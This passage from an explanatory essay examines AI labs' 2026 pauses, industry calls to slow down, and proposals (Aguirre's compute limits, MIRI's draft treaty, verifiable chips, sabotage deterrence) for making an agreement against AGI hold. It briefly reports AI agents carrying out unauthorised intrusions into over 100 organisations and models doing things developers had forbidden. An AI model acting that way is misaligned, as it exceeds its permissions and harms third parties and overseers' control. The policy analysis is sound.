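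Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones. The wait slightly limits the self-improvement that makes a lead so hard to close in Sytsma's model. It would hardly change who won a race, but it would give staff some time to notice a problem before using the model to help build its successor.

### What the pauses cost, and whether rivals slowed

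Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a figure for what it lost. Both kept selling their existing models, so the pauses delayed future revenue but didn't cut off the billions they were already earning. OpenAI paused in August and still released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, in early September. Its second pause lasted 11 days. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" at Anthropic, but six weeks is only half the shortest head start that Sytsma simulated.

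Investors' reactions don't show how much the delay cost Anthropic either. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and the company's value reached $2 trillion that day before falling to around $1.3 trillion. But other AI shares were falling too, and Amodei announced the six-week delay only on 30 November. His decision does show that a company can tell new shareholders about a delay to its next model less than two weeks after its shares begin trading.

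Rivals showed little sign of slowing because a competitor had paused. Anthropic kept releasing models through the autumn, including updates to its most advanced ones, while OpenAI dealt with its September incident. Meta delayed a model but cited its own safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Google and Meta had also reported tests in which models did things their developers hadn't planned or had forbidden. Several companies may therefore have become more careful at about the same time because they had similar problems, rather than in response to each other's restraint.

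A company whose agents break into other people's systems also has strong reasons of its own to stop. OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, and any of them might have complained publicly or sued. Fixing the problem was probably in OpenAI's interest even if no rival paused. Such a pause, like the American decision to give up biological weapons, is weak evidence of whether a party would give up something it still wanted.

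Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei said it was not a response to any particular incident. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay, could end it at any time, and intended to resume training a more capable general model. Under a narrowness agreement, it would have to give up that model, perhaps permanently, even after its engineers had fixed every security problem they knew about.

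### Calls for everyone to slow down

Many people inside the companies thought pauses by one developer at a time weren't enough. Employees called for joint restraint in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who wanted governments, rivals or outside institutions to limit the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep advancing responsibly at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

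Hubinger still thought that Anthropic was trying its best. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that both companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and that neither was acting responsibly. People can share a fear of catastrophe and still disagree about how to respond to it. In the invented example, developers who put the danger at 10% preferred a race to an agreement that everybody kept. Someone may also keep working at a careful company because they think it can reduce the danger by staying in front, even if they believe the race as a whole is reckless.

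On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Evaluators could give each company better evidence about the others, which would help with the promises in Anthropic's own policy. But evaluators slow development only if someone acts on their findings, and neither man committed his company to a slower pace.

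Others rejected the need for the industry to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that it was unnecessary, citing his company's delayed model as a sign that developers could decide for themselves whether to delay a model. President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't, and argued that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

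Bessent's argument assumes that China's decision is fixed, the same assumption that makes racing look unavoidable in Tan's model. It could be right about a pause by the United States alone, but it doesn't apply to a verified agreement that included China. It does show how hard it might be to persuade this American government to seek such an agreement.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of its measures limits how general a model may be or how fast a company may develop it,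 so a company could satisfy its auditor and still race to AGI.

More proposals followed in the autumn, but no binding joint limit on development. In October, Anthropic said that policies against releasing dangerous models might also need to address the speed of research, and it planned to produce a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). In his November essay, Amodei asked for laws to require independent testing, cover models that companies use only internally, and prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.

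California and the European Union have begun to require advanced AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and OpenAI has written a separate document on how it complies. These rules make it harder for a company to abandon safety planning altogether, but they leave much of the plan's content to the company and don't forbid building AGI.

### Is competition a reason or an excuse?

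Companies that say rivals force them to race may be telling the truth, but they would have a motive to say it even if they just wanted to build AGI. The history of Anthropic's policy gives some support to each reading. Worry about being left behind explains why the company tied its promises to its competitors' behaviour, but not why it had earlier left level four undefined or narrowed its security requirements. Some of the policy was becoming difficult or inconvenient for reasons that would have existed without rivals.

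Amodei denies that Anthropic simply follows its commercial interests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger of AI depends on how people build it, so building it doesn't carry a fixed chance of disaster. If so, careful developers can do good by taking part and setting an example. He tells people who accept jobs at Anthropic to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then usually take more interest in it. Competition for staff could therefore spread safety practices, even while competition for customers encourages companies to rush.

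The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so encourages others to race. A company in second place could encourage them in the same way. The post quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but doesn't accept that this makes its overall strategy safe, because thezvi considers even the best current practices far from adequate.

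A developer that wants to slow down but fears being overtaken should welcome rules that also bind its rivals, so a company's support for such rules is one test of the competition argument. Anthropic does reasonably well on this test, since Amodei has asked for mandatory testing. OpenAI's record is more mixed. The New York politician Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company can have good objections to a particular bill, but if it works to prevent common rules, it can't blame their absence for its own speed.

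Supporting audits is also much easier than supporting a ban on AGI. Both companies have stopped for weeks to fix a problem, and OpenAI has withheld a finished model. Neither has permanently given up a general system because of an earlier promise, and the promises that might have required the longest delays were weakened, or left out of newer policies, before anyone had to keep them. An agreement to keep AI narrow that relied on the companies' word would therefore require something they have never done. Rules that also stopped their rivals would remove the reason they most often give for continuing, and their response to a serious proposal for such rules would reveal more about their motives than another voluntary pledge.

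## Aguirre's limits and MIRI's draft treaty as ways to make an agreement hold

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it expected careless rivals to carry on. Two proposals from 2025 would use law, inspections and control of computer chips to make rivals stop too. Aguirre would limit computing power and put the most dangerous systems under strict liability and licensing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to halt progress for decades if necessary. Their *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead.

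Neither proposal would limit the world to strictly narrow AI. Aguirre would allow general systems that remain tools, and MIRI's draft would let people keep using the chatbots they already have. Both aim to stop AI well short of superintelligence, and both would have to deal with cheating much as an agreement to keep AI narrow would.

### What would make cheating unprofitable

In the invented example at the start, a developer that put the chance of catastrophe at 10% expected 7 from breaking the agreement and 1 from keeping it. Inspectors who could only shut its project down had to catch it 86% of the time to deter it. If a penalty instead left the developer with −5 when caught, breaking the agreement would be worth 7 × (1 − *p*) − 5 × *p*, or 7 − 12*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection in time. That falls below 1, the value of keeping the agreement, once *p* exceeds 50%.

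An agreement can also change the other numbers.

| Change | Cheating undetected | Cheating detected | Keeping the agreement | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only shut the project down | 7 | 0 | 1 | 86% |
| They also impose a penalty | 7 | −5 | 1 | 50% |
| The penalty is much heavier | 7 | −17 | 1 | 25% |
| Narrow AI is worth more | 7 | −5 | 4 | 25% |
| A secret project achieves less | 4 | −5 | 1 | 33% |

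Making narrow AI more valuable can therefore discourage defection as much as a far heavier penalty would, and is probably easier to negotiate. A penalty also works only if the defector expects someone to impose it, and the Soviet Union had little reason to expect that over its biological weapons.

### Aguirre's limits

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Aguirre suggests prohibiting training runs above 10^27 FLOP. At realistic efficiency, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip, would take about four months to reach that limit. He would also prohibit any AI system from running faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of the same 100,000 chips.

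A developer might try to avoid the training limit by using a large model's answers to teach a smaller one. Aguirre's accounting rules would add the compute used to train the large model to the small one's total. A model that took 10^25 FLOP to train on the answers of a 10^27 FLOP model would therefore exceed the limit.

He would enforce the limits largely through the chips, since only a few companies can make them. A chip can hold a secret key that lets it sign messages. If a monitoring station receives a signed reply within two thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 300 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working when a licence ran out. Chips in a cluster (a group of connected chips) capable of 10^18 FLOP a second, about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote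 "governor" to keep running.

The United States would start by asking companies to stop training above the limit, while warning other countries that it might lift the pause if they didn't pause too. This is a sensible opening in a stag hunt, because the United States would show restraint without promising to pause alone forever. Registration of training runs above 10^25 FLOP would then become compulsory, followed by the creation of an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Countries that stayed out would have trouble buying advanced chips.

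Liability would change companies' incentives directly. Aguirre proposes making developers pay for any harm done by a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable, even without negligence. Narrow or passive systems would remain under ordinary law, which would make them cheaper to sell and insure. But liability is weakest against the largest harms because, as with Tan's deposit, a company can't pay more than it owns. To cancel the 6 that the invented developer gains by cheating, liability for an accident with a 10% chance would have to be 60, six times the value of winning the race.

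Licensing would become stricter as a system combined more of Aguirre's three properties. A system strong in two would need registration before training and a safety case, a documented argument that its risks are acceptably low. One strong in all three would need advance approval and a guarantee that people could control it. In Keep the Future Human, a guarantee means a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Mathematical proofs might eventually provide such a reason, but so far they work only for simple properties of short programs. AGI below the compute limit would therefore be legal in principle but almost impossible to license.

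These rules would mostly remove the commercial reward for building AGI, since a company couldn't openly sell an unlicensed system. A government that wanted AGI for its army could exempt its own project, so it would need a reason to comply other than enforcement by its own courts.

### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's limits are far lower than Aguirre's.

| | Aguirre | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited training | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models |
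| Training that developers must report | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP |
| Clusters under special supervision | About 1,000 H100s or more | More than 16 H100s |
| Research | No general ban | A ban on research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect |

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is lower than the amount of computation used to train some good models of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. People could keep using older models that exceeded the limit, but developers couldn't train them much further.

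Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list. A new Coalition Technical Body could test the finished model and order a pause if training produced worrying abilities.

Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. At realistic efficiency, 16 of these chips would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a small unregistered cluster could reach the prohibited level only very slowly. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This tracking is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced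 processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

Inspectors could check what the chips were doing by measuring their power use or by repeating a sample of the declared calculations to see whether the answers matched. They could also limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does, so chips joined by slow cables can still run a chatbot but are impractical for training its successor.

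MIRI's draft treaty rejects the option of destroying the chips because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. If the chips were destroyed, a country that wanted to cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others plenty of time to respond. Keeping the chips makes the agreement more valuable to its members but shortens the time to catch a cheat. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in under three hours, so monitoring would have to be continuous.

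The judgement that existing models are safe to run is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought everyday use of those models wouldn't bring superintelligence much closer, because the models weren't capable enough. By late 2026, Anthropic was using newly trained models for research on later ones. An agreement signed now would also need checks on what people asked existing models to do, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting new training.

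### Who can order an inspection

If one country suspected another of hiding chips, it could request a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours. But every member of the Executive Council would have to agree to the request, and the council would at first consist only of the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of itself, just as the Soviet Union could veto a complaint about biological weapons. The council also couldn't formally punish a member without that member's consent.

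The draft partly makes up for this by letting both powers rely on their own intelligence services. They would receive all the information the Coalition Technical Body collected, and could use satellites and other means to check it. Whistleblowers would have protection from retaliation and could claim asylum. A scientist like Pasechnik might then come forward much sooner. Even so, if either power cheated and refused inspection, the other could respond only with outside pressure or an attack.

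This is a serious weakness in the design, because these two governments are the most able to build AGI. A standing right to a set number of inspections, which neither could veto, would give each a better reason to trust the other.

### Countries that stay out or leave

A treaty between the leading countries would give others a chance to catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States alone paused, and that the next competitor might need a couple of years if the United States and China both paused. They therefore drafted their treaty to make staying out unattractive. Members could buy chips and use them under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be forbidden.

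A member could leave, but would have to give 12 months' notice and help the others make sure it couldn't build dangerous AI afterwards. It would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The draft would also allow limits on yearly chip production, so that a country couldn't join, build up a stockpile and then withdraw.

These terms would greatly reduce the value of leaving, but only if the departing country obeyed them. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the chips in the other's data centres, or chips that needed regular licences from several countries. A government might hesitate to let a rival turn off its computers, especially if its hospitals and banks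 depended on them.

### What counts as narrow

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it. They limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because inspectors can count operations. But compute is only a rough guide to generality. OpenAI's GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so it would fall below MIRI's limit. A system that could only drive cars might need more compute.

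Both proposals assume that many useful narrow systems would stay well below the limits. Keep the Future Human gives speech recognition and scientific prediction as examples. MIRI's draft also allows exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses that the head of the Coalition Technical Body considers safe. These exceptions would give developers a strong reason to describe general models as specialised ones.

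Suppose a company asks for an exception to train a medical model. Doctors need to read research, discuss symptoms in ordinary language, interpret statistics and plan treatment, so the company has a plausible reason to train the model on almost everything. The company then adds a filter that rejects non-medical questions. The product looks narrow to a customer, but an engineer could remove the filter and have a general model. Google openly built Med-PaLM 2 from a general model in much the same way.

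Testing the product alone wouldn't reveal this. Inspectors would have to examine the training data and test the model without its filter, both of which MIRI's draft would allow. They could test how well the model writes software or negotiates a contract, and refuse the exception if it does well. But a good medical model might need some of the same abilities, so the regulator would still have to choose a limit on them.

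The exceptions for research are vaguer. The draft permits work on specific applications, including "scientific discovery", as long as the work doesn't advance general abilities towards superintelligence. But a system that could make discoveries across the sciences would be among the most general ever built. Listing narrower applications, such as predicting the structures of molecules, would leave less room for argument, but the list would need constant revision as scientists found new uses for AI.

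Combined systems raise the same problem as Drexler's services. Aguirre would allow a collection of components to be both highly general and highly capable if no component came close to AGI and people could understand and control the whole, but a strict limit on generality would forbid it. Countries would have to decide whether to allow such collections before signing, since each might otherwise build one and accuse the others of cheating.

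MIRI's draft treaty would make disputes over a developer's intent easier to resolve. It would presume that a developer who exceeded the limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove it. Proving intent is hard when the same model can answer medical questions and write better AI software.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit

A fixed limit on compute becomes less strict as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. At that rate, the same ability would need 1/27 of the original compute after three years, or 1/216 if the yearly factor were 6.

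| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Compute needed after three years | Time for a system that needs 10^27 FLOP to need only 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | About 1/3 | 17 years |
| 2.5 times | About 1/16 | 7.5 years |
| 3 times | 1/27 | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1/216 | 3.9 years |

The figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues and is quite uncertain. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which implies a yearly improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Aguirre cites 2.5 for image recognition. A factor of 6, slightly above the range for language models, is therefore pessimistic, and 1.5 is a guess at what might remain if a ban on research worked fairly well.

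Efficiency can also jump suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such discovery could weaken a limit before governments had time to change it.

They could respond by lowering the limits. MIRI's draft would let the head of the Coalition Technical Body do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Repeated reductions would also spread the treaty's burden to many more people. If efficiency tripled every year for three years, the largest cluster allowed without supervision would have to shrink from 16 H100s to less than one to give the same protection. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips, and eventually home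 computers.

This is why the draft restricts research. It would forbid research on how to make general models much more capable or cheaper to train, how to train them outside monitored facilities, and how to make better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview them and track where they work. Some organisations would also have foreign auditors on their premises.

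A research ban may slow progress considerably by taking away salaries, publications and large experiments, but it would be harder to verify than a limit on chips. MIRI's draft treaty acknowledges that two or three people could work on a new approach with ordinary computers. They might not know whether it would matter until it succeeded. Anyone who broke the agreement could also still use existing ideas.

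### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Better hardware could replace some of the inspectors. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study AI chips with a second processor in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could report what the chip had done, in a form that other countries could check without seeing secret data. It could also block calculations that broke agreed rules.

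They ask when a country would gain by cheating first. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth *U*, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first defector wins it, a country does better by complying when

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

Suppose *U* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%. Cheating then pays only if the defector has more than a 74% chance of winning. If detection is so quick that its chance is only 50%, cheating is worth about 0.68, so it complies. If *d* is above 1 − 1/*U*, or 33% in this case, cheating doesn't pay even for a country that is sure to win. (Aarne and Petrie give this border as 1/*U*, but that doesn't follow from their own formula.)

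They conclude that the first defector would probably gain least under an agreement that only required chips to report. Its rival would find out quickly and could start racing with its own unrestricted chips. When chips enforce the rules themselves, cheating is harder, but a country that got around the restrictions would have a larger advantage because everyone else's chips would still be restricted. If that gave it a 90% chance of winning, cheating would be worth about 1.22. A software flaw could give a country this advantage by unlocking thousands of chips at once.

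Reporting would also leave every country with large numbers of chips that it could immediately use for forbidden training, so if the agreement collapsed, the race could be extremely fast. Aarne and Petrie note that fear of such a race might discourage cheating. That deterrent seems fragile, because it fails if one government underestimates the danger.

Their result also depends heavily on the size of the prize, *U*. If *U* is 2, cheating is worthwhile once the chance of winning exceeds 56%. If *U* is 10, as in the invented example, a chance of 11% is enough, and quick detection alone would not deter anyone. Sytsma's much lower estimate of what agents are worth would make an agreement far more secure, but that estimate leaves out the value of power over rivals. Treating defeat by another country as no better than a global catastrophe also makes cheating look less attractive than it would be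 to a government that preferred defeat to extinction.

A country that is already ahead may refuse to join. If it had an 80% chance of winning, and *U* and *d* were still 1.5 and 10%, it would expect 1.08 from racing and only 1 from signing. Its rival could offer concessions to make up the difference. If *d*, the chance of catastrophe, were 20%, the country would expect only 0.96 from racing and would sign without concessions.

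All this assumes that both countries trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it jointly, or giving each chip two security processors, one from each side, that must both authorize the chip to run. Inspectors could also test a random sample of new devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one fake if there were 1,000 fakes, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls secure against a capable state would take two to five years to develop, and they knew of little progress by late 2025. An agreement signed soon would therefore need people in the data centres.

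### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a standoff they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each country would hold back from seeking dominance through AI because it would know that its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing data centres.

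In the invented example, such a threat removes the 7 a defector hopes to gain, and it works without trust or a signed agreement. It also addresses Hunter Ash's worry that retaliation would come too late, because the attack would come before the system was finished.

However, the attacker would have to know when to act. Suppose that one of every 100 large data centres is secretly training AGI, and that an intelligence service correctly identifies 90% of guilty sites but wrongly accuses 5% of innocent ones. For every 100 sites, it would accuse about one guilty site and five innocent ones, so about 85% of attacks based on this evidence would hit innocent sites. Waiting for better evidence would reduce these mistakes but give a real AGI project more time.

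Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, and to the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and China have them, and either might treat an attack on its most valuable industry as the start of a larger one. The threat of sabotage could also encourage both countries to bury or disperse their data centres, which would make verification harder.

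MIRI's draft treaty allows sabotage as a last resort. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could seize chips, disrupt the work with cyberattacks or destroy hardware by force. Except in an emergency, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop, try to protect civilians, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

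Clear rules should make misunderstandings less likely than threats alone would, and declared data centres would give each side better evidence. But the promise not to retaliate would be hardest to keep when it was needed, just after one nuclear power had bombed another. The Executive Council would review each attack, but it decides by consensus, so an attacker on the council could block a ruling against itself. The threat of attack is more believable against a small country than between the two powers whose restraint matters most.

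### Secret projects, concentrated power and lost benefits

The danger of secret projects depends on how much computing power a government can hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the efficiency they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days but would need 32 years to reach 10^27.

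Those 32 years fall to about 14 months if efficiency triples every year for three years. Secret projects are therefore a manageable problem while AGI needs enormous compute, but a much more serious one once it needs less. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence services would together catch most large projects, but admit that governments might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of ending the agreement.

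Enforcement would also concentrate power. American and Chinese officials could approve or refuse other countries' research, and a government could use the monitoring of chips and scientists against its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might otherwise control the first superintelligence, a technology without equal. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness, and requiring several countries to agree before those powers are used.

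That reply will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and remain under human control. Anyone who doubts this is weighing new surveillance now against a concentration of power that may never happen. Smaller countries can also object that they would be accepting limits that two rivals could change without them. Aguirre would spread the benefits of permitted AI through public ownership and assistants legally bound to serve their users, but this would give those countries little say in the rules.

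The final objection is that people would lose what AGI could give them, a loss that RAND tried to estimate with a growth model. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre replies that better tools would let existing biologists and physicists make much of the same progress. He accepts that cures would come more slowly and that this is a real loss. But humanity could still build AGI later if someone found a safe way, whereas it might not recover from building a dangerous one too early.

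This is a strong argument for people who expect to benefit from a long future, but others would give up more by accepting it. A patient whose disease AGI might have cured in ten years can't benefit from a cure that arrives in thirty. A political leader who thinks AGI would secure the country's position may also care more about the next decade than the next century. Useful narrow AI, especially in medicine, would help persuade both, so it would be worth more to the agreement than its direct earnings suggest.
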